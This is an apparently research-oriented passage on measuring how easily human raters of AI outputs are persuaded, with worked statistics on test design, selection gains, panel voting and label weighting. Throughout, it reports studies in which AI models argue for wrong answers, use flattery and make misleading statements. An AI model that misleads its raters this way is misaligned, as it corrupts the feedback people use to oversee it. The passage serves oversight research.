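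Individuals can differ a lot in susceptibility even when these groups have similar averages, because each group could contain the same mixture of people whose opinions change a lot and people whose opinions hardly change. If individuals were as alike as the groups, a susceptibility test would mostly measure chance. An experiment that gives each person one message can't identify the more susceptible people, because we don't know what each person would have thought without it. The overall spread of opinions doesn't help much either. Suppose attitudes have a standard deviation of 30 points without the message, and the message's effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across people. If the two are unrelated, the standard deviation of attitudes among readers rises only to about 31.6 points.

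The Talk2AI study supports the view that differences in susceptibility are stable. Carrillo and colleagues explained little of the variation in reported opinion change with measured traits and features of the conversations, but much more once they accounted for how high or low each participant's answers usually were. The same was true of their other three questions.

| Question after each conversation | Explained by measured features | With personal baselines | Increase |
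|---|---|---|---|
| How much has your opinion changed? | 17% | 55% | 38 points |
| How convinced are you of your initial arguments? | 11% | 44% | 33 points |
| How human did the chatbot seem? | 21% | 64% | 43 points |
| How much of an imaginary €100 would you keep instead of donating? | 6% | 43% | 38 points |

Some of this week-to-week consistency may come from how people used the answer slider. Answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and someone who habitually leaves a slider near the middle will give similar answers whatever the chatbot writes. Personal baselines also added about as much to the donation question as to the one about opinion change. People may be consistently generous, but slider habits would produce the same pattern.

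Each participant also kept the same topic and model throughout. Someone who already agreed with the chatbot about climate change would have had little to reconsider in any of the four weeks, but might have changed their mind about health misinformation. Differences in how persuasive the topics or models were on average can't explain the 55%, since separate analyses of each topic and each model gave totals between 53% and 65%. But these analyses can't show how the same person would have responded to another topic or model, which a developer needs to know if raters will judge many kinds of output.

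Jones and colleagues had each participant discuss five quiz questions, though with a single advisor in one sitting. Their published data could show whether people who gave in on one question were more likely to give in on the next. The estimate would be rough, because the advisor disagreed with each person's initial answer only three times.

Liu and colleagues' quiz gives a better idea of how large the differences might be. The share of Claude's deceptive arguments that each person followed had a standard deviation of 32 points, but each person saw only about five such arguments, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of a little over 20 points. Some of that must reflect what people already knew about the questions, so susceptibility itself probably varied less.

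### A questionnaire about being persuaded

A shorter route is to ask people about characteristics that might make them easy to persuade. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, developed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II) mainly to study why people fall for scams. They took statements from existing questionnaires, tested them on 779 online workers, mostly in India and the United States, and kept 54. People rate how well these statements describe them. The statements cover ten characteristics:

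- need for cognition
- self-control
- thinking about future consequences
- wanting to be consistent
- seeking sensation
- being influenced by other people
- wanting to be unique
- avoiding similarity to others
- willingness to take financial and ethical risks
- attitudes towards advertising

The full scale has an internal consistency of about 0.94, where 1 would mean that all the statements measured exactly the same thing. A long questionnaire can score this high even when its statements are only loosely related, and the average correlation between two statements here is about 0.25. Internal consistency also doesn't show that people would get the same score next month, or that high scorers are easier to persuade. Modic and colleagues checked the scale against people's own reports of finding scams plausible, responding to them and losing money, which is quite different from judging an AI's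 answer.

Jones and colleagues used this questionnaire in their first three quiz experiments. Across the three combined, persuaders succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in full-scale score. The estimates were positive and similar in size in all three experiments, but only the one from the third and largest was statistically significant, probably because the smaller experiments had too few participants to detect the relationship. The need-for-cognition statements alone predicted persuasion just as well, so the other nine parts of the questionnaire seem to add little.

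If people's true persuasion rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 3.9 points per standard deviation of questionnaire score would mean a correlation of 0.39 between the score and the true rate. The questionnaire would then account for about 15% of the variance in true rates.

### Designing a test with seeded items

A direct test can use seeded items. Suppose raters compare two responses to the question of whether a bathtub full to the brim overflows when the ice floating in it melts. The developer prepares three versions:

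- **No argument:** the responses are simply "Yes" and "No".
- **A case for the right answer:** "No" comes with an explanation that floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface.
- **A case for the wrong answer:** "Yes" comes with a fluent argument that the ice above the surface must add water to the bath.

Software should choose the version at random for each rater, and each rater should see only one version of an item. If the developer chose by hand, the arguments for wrong answers might end up on questions where those answers already sounded plausible. The developer then couldn't tell whether raters chose a wrong answer because the question was difficult or because the argument was persuasive.

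The version with no argument is necessary because people often choose wrong answers unaided. Jones and colleagues accounted for this by estimating how often participants would have switched by chance. If someone's confidence in their first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate is (1 − c)/2. In the final round of their first experiment, which used questions people were unsure about, the estimate averaged 40%, so the advisors' 79% success rate overstated the effect of their arguments. In the final round of the third experiment, which used answers people were very sure of, the estimate was about 3%.

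In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen (2026) used a similar design with human-written statements. They showed 5,121 adults in five European countries eight claims about climate change, four true and four false. For each participant, software added a persuasion technique, such as name-calling or an appeal to authority, to five claims and left the other three plain. They then calculated each person's susceptibility as the difference in average agreement between the two sets.

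On average, the techniques lowered agreement slightly, by 0.1 points on a six-point scale. Name-calling lowered it by 0.26 points, while appeals to authority and false either–or choices made people agree a little more with false claims. Crude rhetoric would therefore make a poor test for raters. A developer should first test whether the arguments persuade some people.

The individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. With so few claims per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1, so roughly two-thirds of the variance was probably noise.

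The uneven split between five claims and three also makes some people look more susceptible than they are. Suppose someone gives every true claim a 6 and every false claim a 1, however the claim is worded. If three true claims and two false ones include a technique, this person's average is 4 with techniques and 2.7 without. The difference is 1.3 points, even though the techniques had no effect on this person. This could partly explain why Bruns and colleagues found larger effects, in either direction, among people with extreme views about climate change. It might also explain why people with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test initially seemed more affected, a relationship that disappeared when the analysis included other characteristics.

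A rater test can avoid this problem by giving each rater a similar mix of topics and difficulty in all three versions. The arguments for right and wrong answers should also be about equally long. In the climate experiment, claims with a technique averaged 65 words and plain claims averaged 42, so length may have contributed to the effects.

### Choosing the arguments

The arguments used in the test should come from the models that raters will judge, because models differ in how they persuade. On the same questions, Jones and colleagues found flattery in 40% of GPT-4.5's conversations and 8% of GPT-5's. When defending wrong answers, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A rater who is good at ignoring flattery might therefore do well in a test built with GPT-4.5 and badly in one built with GPT-5.

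Fixed written arguments are easier to compare than live conversations. When the AI advisors had to defend a false answer, they gave up in 11% of conversations with people who initially disagreed and in under 3% with people who initially agreed. Giving up lowered the advisors' success rate among people who disagreed from 71% to 8%. If a rater's objections make the model give up, that rater faces an easier test than one who accepts its argument, and the test would exaggerate the difference between them. Models also gave up more often as the session went on, in about 2% of conversations about false answers in the first round and 13% in the fifth.

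If raters will talk to the model in their real work, the test still needs some live conversations, and someone should check the transcripts for lapses like these. GPT-5 did not give up in any of its 702 conversations, so the problem may be smaller with newer models.

Telling a model to defend a wrong answer only approximates what raters face. Jones and colleagues point out that an AI might argue better for a position it chose itself, or when its mistake is unintentional. A developer could therefore include unintentional mistakes in the test, such as wrong responses that ordinary raters approved and specialists later corrected.

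The developer also needs a steady supply of new items. Raters remember questions and may discuss them with one another, and feedback on an item reveals its answer. A rater who recognises the bathtub question can get it right without evaluating any argument.

### Scoring for discernment

Let R be a rater's accuracy when the AI argues for the right answer, W the accuracy when it argues for the wrong one, and P the accuracy with no argument. Arguments for right answers raise the rater's accuracy by R − P, and arguments for wrong answers lower it by P − W. Discernment is the difference between these two effects:

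(R − P) − (P − W) = R + W − 2P.

The table shows four invented raters. The last column gives their average accuracy on items with arguments, half of them for the right answer.

| Rater | R | P | W | Discernment | Accuracy with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily led | 85% | 70% | 50% | −5 points | 67.5% |
| Stubborn | 75% | 70% | 65% | 0 points | 70% |
| Discerning | 85% | 70% | 65% | +10 points | 75% |
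| Expert | 97% | 95% | 85% | −8 points | 91% |

The first three raters know the same amount, so their discernment scores put them in the right order. But the expert has the worst discernment score and by far the best accuracy. Someone who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points from good arguments and can lose much more from bad ones.

A developer should therefore rank raters by their accuracy on items with arguments, or by d′, which also accounts for how readily they accept arguments in general. The items without arguments help explain a low score. A rater who also does badly on those probably needs to be assigned a different subject, while one who does badly only when the AI argues for a wrong answer may benefit from feedback.

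### How many items the test needs

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between raters. If true scores have a standard deviation of σ and chance adds a variance of e², then

reliability = σ² / (σ² + e²).

An answer that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. For a rate over n items, such as accuracy, e² is therefore 0.25/n. For the difference between the rates on n items with arguments and m items without, e² is 0.25/n + 0.25/m.

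Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (0.10) and accuracy is near 50%. A simple rate over 40 items then has a reliability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00625), or about 0.62. If the developer instead splits the 40 items into 20 with arguments and 20 without, and scores the difference between the two rates, reliability falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.025), or about 0.29. Each rate now rests on 20 items, which doubles its chance variance, and taking the difference adds the two variances together, so the total is four times as large.

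The next table extends the calculation to longer tests and to true differences of 20 points. It also shows how often a test would rank two randomly chosen raters correctly, assuming true scores and noise are both normally distributed. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Score | Reliability, true SD 10 points | Pairs in the right order, true SD 10 points | Reliability, true SD 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
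| Simple rate, 40 items | 0.62 | 79% | 0.86 |
| Difference, 20 and 20 items | 0.29 | 68% | 0.62 |
| Difference, 40 and 40 items | 0.44 | 73% | 0.76 |
| Difference, 80 and 80 items | 0.62 | 79% | 0.86 |

A difference score needs 160 items to be as reliable as a simple rate over 40 items. With 20 items of each kind, a large difference mostly reflects luck. If arguments lower one rater's accuracy by 20 points more than average, the best estimate of that rater's true difference from the average is about six points. The full discernment score is even noisier, because it counts accuracy without arguments twice. With 20 items in each of the three versions, its reliability would be about 0.12.

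Even these figures probably make the difference scores look better than they are. The table assumes the same true spread for every score, but accuracy on items with arguments varies with both knowledge and susceptibility. Subtracting accuracy without arguments removes much of the variation due to knowledge, so the true spread of the difference scores is likely to be smaller.

One way to reduce the noise is to have raters answer each question before and after they see the argument, as Jones and colleagues did, and compare the two answers. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it more than they otherwise would, and raters don't normally record an answer before reading a response.

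The formula also assumes that every item provides new evidence. Ten questions about floating objects may all depend on the same piece of knowledge, so they provide less evidence than ten questions on different subjects. Scores also depend partly on luck if some raters get harder items than others. A developer can correct for much of this by comparing each answer with the average answer from other raters who saw the same version of the item.

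If true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the developer would need 100 items to reach a reliability of 0.8 with a simple rate. At three minutes each, the items would take an applicant five hours, which is a lot to ask. The developer could instead spread them through a rater's first weeks, but if one task in 20 is a seeded item, the rater will have completed 2,000 tasks by the time the test is finished.

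### Checking whether the scores last

A reliable score from one sitting could still reflect a temporary state, such as tiredness or a reaction to a recent news story about AI mistakes, so the developer needs to test some raters again. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes such a check for a 13-item questionnaire about how critically people use AI. The researchers retested 92 people after one week and 122 after two weeks, which gave people more time to forget their first answers. They had calculated that they needed at least 90 people for a reasonably precise estimate.

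A retest for raters should use new items. Even if susceptibility were perfectly stable, scores on two 40-item tests, each with a reliability of 0.62, would correlate at only 0.62. Dividing the observed correlation by the reliability corrects for this measurement error, so an observed correlation of 0.40 would imply a correlation of about 0.65 between raters' true scores.

The developer should also change the topic for some raters and the model for others. If scores stay similar over time but change with the topic, raters need a separate score for each field. If scores change with the model, the developer will have to retest raters for each new model.

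## Calculating what selection gains

A developer who ranks applicants by susceptibility and hires the least susceptible will get raters who are harder to persuade than the average applicant. The size of the gain depends on how many applicants the developer can turn away and how well the ranking predicts persuasion. Based on the best questionnaire evidence so far, hiring one applicant in five would lower persuaders' success rate by five or six percentage points, a gain that a single model update could cancel.

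### The selection formula

Plant and animal breeders use a simple formula for the same problem:

expected gain = i × b.

Here b is the slope, the number of percentage points by which persuader success falls for each standard deviation of improvement in applicants' scores. The selection intensity i is how far the average score of the people hired lies above the average of all applicants, in standard deviations. If scores follow a normal curve and the developer hires a share α of applicants,

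i = φ(z) / α,

where z is the cut-off score that a share α of applicants exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. For a developer who hires half the applicants, z is 0, φ(z) is 0.399 and i is 0.80.

The susceptibility questionnaire that Jones and colleagues used had a slope of 3.9 points, which gives these gains:

| Share of applicants hired | Selection intensity | Fall in persuader success |
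|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 3.1 points |
| A fifth | 1.40 | 5.5 points |
| A tenth | 1.75 | 6.8 points |
| A hundredth | 2.67 | 10.4 points |

The returns from stricter selection diminish quickly. Hiring a tenth of applicants instead of a fifth adds only 1.4 points but doubles the number of applicants needed to fill 50 places, from 250 to 500.

The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.6 points, so hiring the least susceptible fifth could lower persuader success by 1.6 to 9.3 points. The formula assumes that the slope is the same for very high and very low scorers, and that job applicants answer the questionnaire as honestly as students did. The 3.9-point estimate also applies only to conversations in which the AI argued against the participant's first answer. If that happens on a quarter of a project's items, hiring the least susceptible fifth would mean the AI changes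 about 1.4 fewer labels in every 100.

Lower persuader success doesn't necessarily mean better labels, because the slope averages over true and false arguments. Suppose hiring the least susceptible fifth lowers success by 5.5 points for both kinds. If the AI is right in a share q of its disagreements with raters, their accuracy in those disagreements changes by

(1 − 2q) × 5.5 points.

Accuracy rises by 3.3 points when the AI is right in 20% of disagreements and stays the same at 50%. At 60%, roughly the share in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, it falls by 1.1 points. If the whole slope came from false arguments, and these made up half of the total, the selected raters' acceptance rate would instead be about 11 points lower for false arguments and unchanged for true ones.

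### What a better test would gain

A test with seeded items should have a steeper slope than a questionnaire, because it measures persuasion directly. If raters' true persuasion rates have a standard deviation of σ, the slope is

b = σ × √reliability,

since the square root of a test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and the true rates. The next table applies this to a 40-item test scored as a simple rate.

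| Score | Slope | Hiring half | Hiring a fifth | Hiring a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 3.9 points | 3.1 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| 40-item test, true SD 10 points | 7.8 points | 6.3 | 11.0 | 13.8 |
| 40-item test, true SD 20 points | 18.6 points | 14.8 | 26.0 | 32.6 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since prior knowledge explained part of the similar spread in Liu and colleagues' quiz. Even with a standard deviation of 10 points, selecting raters with the test would gain twice as much as selecting them with the questionnaire. By the same formula, the questionnaire's 54 statements predict persuasion about as well as four or five seeded items.

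### From one rater to a panel

Developers often collect several labels for an item and accept the majority's choice. Suppose the AI argues for a wrong answer and misleads 60% of raters. That is a realistic figure, since in first conversations Jones and colleagues' AI advisors talked 60% of people out of a correct answer. If each of 11 raters is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

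P = Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from 11. With p at 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time. If the developer hires the least susceptible fifth and the share misled falls to 54.5%, the majority is right 38% of the time.

In both cases the panel is less accurate than a single member. When most raters are misled, a vote usually goes to the wrong answer, and a bigger panel makes this more likely. With 101 raters, the majority would be right about 2% of the time before selection and 18% after it. As the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785, voting improves on a single judge only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.

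The same fall of 5.5 points has very different effects depending on where it starts.

| Raters misled, before → after selection | Majority of 11 right, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% → 74.5% | 1% → 4% | 3 points |
| 60% → 54.5% | 25% → 38% | 13 points |
| 55% → 49.5% | 37% → 51% | 15 points |
| 40% → 34.5% | 75% → 86% | 11 points |
| 20% → 14.5% | 98.8% → 99.8% | 1 point |

Selecting raters improves a panel's accuracy most when about half the raters are misled, because one or two people then often decide the vote. Near that point, each extra percentage point of individual accuracy adds about 2.7 points to the accuracy of an 11-person panel and about 8 points to that of a 101-person panel. When nearly all or hardly any raters are misled, a few better raters seldom change the result.

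A better test could bring the share of raters who are misled below half. If 60% are misled before selection and true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, hiring the top fifth on the 40-item test would lower the share to 49%, and the panel's majority would be right 53% of the time. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the share would fall to 34% and the majority would be right 87% of the time.

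A whole project's gain depends on how many of its items are close to that point. If half the items mislead 80% of raters and the other half mislead 20%, selection raises individual accuracy by 5.5 points but the panel's accuracy by less than two. In Jones and colleagues' preliminary study, half of the questions had accuracy between 38% and 58% before anyone argued about them, but ordinary rating work may contain fewer items this hard.

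Majority voting can also make a panel more accurate when selection only makes its members stricter. Jones and colleagues' advisors persuaded 82% of people in first conversations when they argued for the correct answer. If selection lowers this rate by 5.5 points too, the majority's accuracy on those items falls only from 99% to 97%, while its accuracy on items with false arguments rises from 25% to 38%. With equal numbers of both kinds of item, the panel's accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, even though its members are no more accurate on average.

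The developer could gain more than this by changing the voting rule. If an unselected panel accepted the AI's answer only when at least eight of the 11 raters did, it would be right on 70% of items with false arguments and 88% of those with true ones, or 79% overall. The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right, but a developer should try changing the rule before rejecting four applicants in five.

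### Human and AI persuaders

The gain from selection seems small compared with the difference between persuaders. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of all conversations and the human persuaders in 65%. In first conversations where the advisor disagreed with the participant, the figures were 83% and 50%.

The 18-point difference in all conversations is more than three times the gain from hiring the least susceptible fifth. A developer would have to hire about one applicant in 200,000 to offset it with the questionnaire, and the straight-line formula behind that estimate is unreliable so far from the average.

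The human persuaders were not a strong comparison, though. They were ordinary online participants, and about half the time the software assigned them to argue against their own answer. They used mathematics in 13% of conversations, compared with 59% for GPT-5, and their messages were about a quarter as long. They also gave up their position in 6% of conversations.

But elite debaters were also less persuasive than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants in the debater experiments who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The average difference was 16.5 points, close to the 18 points in the quiz.

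### How soon a better model could cancel the gain

A developer who has an AI model needs to know how much more persuasive the next version will be. In their 2025 experiments on 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power raised its effect on attitudes by 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among models that companies had already tuned for public use, the estimate was only 0.3 points, and the true increase could easily be zero.

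Changes in later training mattered more. OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 8.6 points and its March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. In a head-to-head comparison, the difference was 3.5 points. The share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower for the newer version.

Hackenburg and colleagues produced similar gains. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then had a small open model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and send the one with the highest score. This best-of-N selection raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, but added only about 0.6 points to the effect of models that companies had already tuned.

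How long the gain from selection would last depends on how these attitude points compare with persuader success. If one attitude point equals one point of persuader success, an increase of 3.5 points in just under eight months would reach 5.5 points in about a year. But people change their opinions on policy less readily than their answers to a quiz, so comparing proportional increases may be fairer. A model's effect would have to grow by about 10% to push persuader success from 54.5% back to 60%. The GPT-4o update increased the effect by more than a third, and at a steady rate that growth would reach 10% in a little over two months. Achieving the 10% increase through computing power alone would take about four times as much computing power.

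A rough estimate is therefore two months to a year, but progress won't be steady. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were probably much larger than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and were less persuasive. Models also improve less at writing a single message than at holding a conversation. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of their advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. Those models are now old, but the result suggests the gain could last longer for raters who only read finished responses.

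Differences between current models can be as large as the gain from selection. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had four chatbots argue against the existing views of 6,157 people on the US minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how far each chatbot moved the share of people supporting the policy towards the side it argued for, compared with a control group. Standard errors are in brackets.

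| Model | Both issues | Minimum wage only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points (5.1) | 16.7 points (1.4) |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points (2.9) | 14.5 points (1.4) |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points (4.2) | 13.6 points (1.4) |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points (3.0) | 10.7 points (1.4) |

The most and least persuasive models differed by 6.9 points across both issues. The standard errors are too large to rule out chance, but the six-point difference on the minimum wage is about three times its standard error. In an earlier experiment with 12,988 people, a Claude model was also the most persuasive on both issues. A developer who hired the least susceptible fifth of applicants and then switched from the least persuasive of these models to the most persuasive would lose roughly what selection had gained.

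Even a change of instructions could have that effect. GPT-5 moved support by 20.4 points when Chen and colleagues told it only to persuade, and by 11.0 points when they told it to rely on facts and evidence. The instruction to rely on facts and evidence made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive. The drop for GPT-5 could be due to chance, although GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the earlier experiment.

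Models may differ less in other settings. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared five models that tried to steer people towards sponsored products and found no significant differences between them after correcting for multiple comparisons. Their success rates still ranged from 29% to 51% when they had to be subtle, so the experiment may have had too few people per model to detect real differences.

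### Whether resistant raters stay resistant

Selection still helps when a new model misleads raters often enough to cancel the gain. If the model misleads everyone 5.5 percentage points more often, the rate at which selected raters are misled would return to 60%, but the rate for unselected raters would be 65.5%. A majority of 11 selected raters would be right 25% of the time, compared with 14% for an unselected panel.

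The difference between the two groups might also shrink once a model persuades nearly everyone, because people would then have little room to differ. If selection still produced the same proportional reduction in the odds of being misled, the 5.5-point difference at 60% would fall to about two points when the model misled 90% of unselected raters.

Selection would remain most useful if better models misled susceptible people more often but resistant people only slightly more often. Suppose half of the applicants are misled 50% of the time and the other half 70%, for an average of 60%. If a new model misleads the susceptible half 90% of the time and the resistant half still 50%, the average rises to 70%. Hiring only the resistant half would then lower the share misled by 20 points instead of 10. This could happen if resistant raters know the correct answers, since they can still check a more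 fluent argument against the facts.

No study appears to have directly tested which of these happens. Jones and colleagues measured confidence in all four of their experiments, but they left the susceptibility questionnaire out of the fourth, the only one with GPT-5. Each additional 10 points of confidence in an initial answer lowered the odds of persuasion by 11%, 24% and 24% in the first three experiments and by 21% in the fourth. Confidence therefore seems to have protected people about as well in the fourth experiment as in the earlier ones, but the 21% figure combines GPT-5 with the human persuaders.

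The closest test comes from the experiments with debaters and other human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 characteristics of the participants changed AI's lead over humans, and two did. AI led by 8.7 points among people who were relatively opposed to the policy beforehand and by 3.7 among those who were relatively favourable, who had less room to move. It led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. The other 12 made no clear difference, which suggests that a stronger persuader mostly moves different kinds of people by similar extra amounts, with a little less effect on the well informed. But the experiments measured opinions with no correct answer, and they compared AI with people rather than a newer model with an older one.

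A developer could run the missing test with seeded items. Selected and unselected raters would each judge some items with arguments from the old model and some with arguments from the new one. The developer would then check whether the difference in how often selected and unselected raters were misled had changed between the two models. Detecting that a 5.5-point difference had halved would take about 10,000 judgements for each of the four combinations of rater type and model. That is far more than the experiments on quiz questions collected, but a large rating project could collect that many.

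## Weighting raters instead of excluding them

A developer who hires only the least susceptible fifth of applicants loses some information that many of the others could have supplied. The developer could instead keep more raters and give some labels more weight than others. This can work better than exclusion if the developer knows how accurate each rater is. But without known answers, developers usually estimate accuracy from how often raters agree with each other. If one argument fools most of a panel, this method gives the most weight to the people who were fooled.

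### Log-odds weights

Nitzan and Paroush studied how a group should combine the votes of people with different abilities in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose raters choose between two answers that were equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each rater is right with a known probability p, independently of the others. The most accurate rule gives each rater the weight

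w = ln(p / (1 − p)),

adds up the weights behind each answer, and picks the answer with the larger total. A rater with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1 of being right and a weight of 1.39. One with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so the first rater counts about 3.4 times as much. A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, which turns the vote into evidence for the other answer.

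In a panel with two raters who are each right 80% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 81.5% of the time. Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 84.7%, because the two better raters decide whenever they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. Excluding the three weaker raters would lower accuracy to 80%, because the remaining two would have to choose at random whenever they disagreed.

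Weighting changes decisions only if raters differ enough in accuracy. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the conditions under which the weighted rule and a simple majority reach the same decisions. If three raters are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, any two outweigh the third, so the weights change nothing. If they are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, the best rater outweighs the other two and decides alone.

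In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out that a developer can easily adjust the rule if one answer is more likely beforehand. They call independence the only truly restrictive assumption, and persuasion violates it.

### Separate weights for approvals and rejections

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a rater is strict or lenient. In *Learning From Crowds*, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) trained software on medical images labelled by several radiologists. They gave each radiologist one rate for correctly identifying cancers and another for correctly identifying harmless lesions. The equivalents for someone judging AI outputs are the hit rate H, the share of correct outputs they approve, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong outputs they approve. An approval then multiplies the odds that the output is correct by H / F, and a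 rejection multiplies them by (1 − H) / (1 − F).

The table applies this to raters A and B from the earlier comparison and to an easily persuaded rater C.

| Rater | Accepts correct outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | Approval multiplies the odds by | Rejection multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.38 |
| B (very strict) | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 0.78 |
| C (easily persuaded) | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.33 |

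C approves most outputs, so C's approval means little, but C's rejection is slightly stronger evidence against an output than A's. B rejects most outputs, so B's approvals are informative and B's rejections are nearly worthless. In Raykar and colleagues' formula, a rater's total weight is ln(H / (1 − H)) + ln((1 − F) / F), which is 2.2 for A and 1.35 for both B and C. An easily persuaded rater can therefore be as useful as a very strict one if the developer treats approvals and rejections differently.

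### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Developers rarely know these rates in advance. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced the same problem with patient records, where several people may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Their method alternates between two steps, usually after taking the majority's label as a provisional answer for each item:

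1. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers and estimate how often the rater gives each label when each answer is true.
2. Use those rates as weights to recalculate the probability of each answer.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, but the process can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

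Dawid and Skene's method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining labels from 12 simulated raters, five of them experts and seven mediocre, with three labels per item. Majority voting and a simple reliability-weighted vote both recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.7%. When the raters' error rates depended on the true category, the first two methods both fell to 79.4%, but Dawid and Skene's method still recovered 88.1% because it estimates a separate error rate for each category.

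Its key assumption, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, is that once we know the true answer, one rater's label gives no further information about another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the labels may not determine a unique solution, especially when many are missing. Missing labels are normal in a rating project because each person sees only a fraction of the items.

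Raykar and colleagues admit in a footnote that the independence assumption is generally false. For example, almost every radiologist labels an advanced cancer correctly because it is easy to see. That agreement does little harm because the label is right, but a persuasive argument can lead raters to agree on a wrong answer.

### Reward models that allow for different raters

Dawid and Skene's method needs several labels per item, but many preference datasets have only one. A developer can instead build differences between raters into the reward model by adding a reliability θ for each rater to the Bradley–Terry formula:

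P(rater prefers B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ × [r(A) − r(B)])).

If B scores two points higher than A, a rater with reliability θ = 1 prefers B 88% of the time, one with θ = 0.2 prefers B 60% of the time, and one with θ = 0 chooses at random. Training estimates the scores and the reliabilities together, and labels from raters with a low θ have less influence on the scores.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses this model with θ between 0 and 1, where θ measures how committed a rater is. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead assumes that a rater judges some comparisons carefully and guesses at random on the rest. A rater who is careful on 60% of comparisons, and always right on those, is right on 80% overall. In both models, a rater can do no worse than guess, so neither can represent a diligent rater whom an argument leads to the wrong answer more often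 than not, as happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators in the reading task.

A rater's reliability can also change from one comparison to the next. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four teachers who were each reliable in a different part of a task. When the software picked a teacher at random for each comparison, the trained agents earned average rewards of 396 for balancing a pole on a cart and 259 for walking. Picking the most reliable teacher for each comparison raised the averages to 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the pole results varied widely. The software also had information about which teacher was best, which nobody has for real people. Still, the result suggests that one reliability score per rater is too crude if persuasive arguments affect some comparisons and not others.

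Two methods set a separate reliability for each comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) changes the equivalent of θ so that comparisons probably distorted by a cognitive bias count for less. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means that the label is reliable, 0.5 means that it carries no information, and 0 means that it points the wrong way. This scale can describe a persuaded rater. But a model that can treat any label as reversed could treat all of them that way, so the method penalises exceptions and works only if most comparisons are reliable.

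In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to real preference data. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The average estimated reliability was 0.65, and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so these scores reflected a lack of data more than bad judgement. Huang and colleagues then trained language models on the inferred labels, giving more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agreed.

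A small model trained with a standard method won 43.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark, and the same model trained with the reliability-aware version won 46.6%. Without the step that estimated the raters' reliability, it won 42.5%, so the gain depended on that step. Most other combinations also improved, though a few got slightly worse. But these benchmarks use AI judges, and the labels measured helpfulness, which can't be checked against correct answers. The gains therefore don't show that the method gave more weight to raters who resisted wrong answers.

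### How a shared mistake reverses the weights

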